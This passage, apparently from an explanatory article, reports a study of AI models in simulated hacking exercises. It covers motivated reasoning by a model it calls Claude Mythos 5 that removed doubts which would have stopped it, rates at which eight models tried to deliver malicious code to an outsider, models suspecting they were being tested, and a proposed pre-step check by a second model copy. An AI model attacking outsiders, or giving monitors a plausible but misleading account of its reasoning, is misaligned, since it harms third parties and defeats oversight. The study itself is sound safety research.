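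Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may have favoured it, but lack the information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in separate incidents involving Claude models.

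In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it has doubts, and Mythos 5's reasoning tended to remove doubts that would have kept it from its goal. The danger in the game came from an AI that was overconfident by accident. A model that becomes more confident when confidence helps it reach its goal is more dangerous, because it will be most confident in the cases where it most needs to ask. It can also mislead people who monitor its reasoning, since they will read a plausible account of why the action is harmless.

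The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
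| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 seems mostly to have lacked the means to misbehave. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. All the exercises involved hacking, so the results also may not apply to other tasks.

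As a possible safeguard, a separate copy of the model could answer the researchers' question before any risky step, and software could halt the task if the answer was that a real person would be harmed. This would have stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks when the summary contained enough evidence. With fewer than about four of the added facts, the model usually gave the wrong answer, and the check would have let the attack through. AISI has been strengthening its test environments on the principle that they must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
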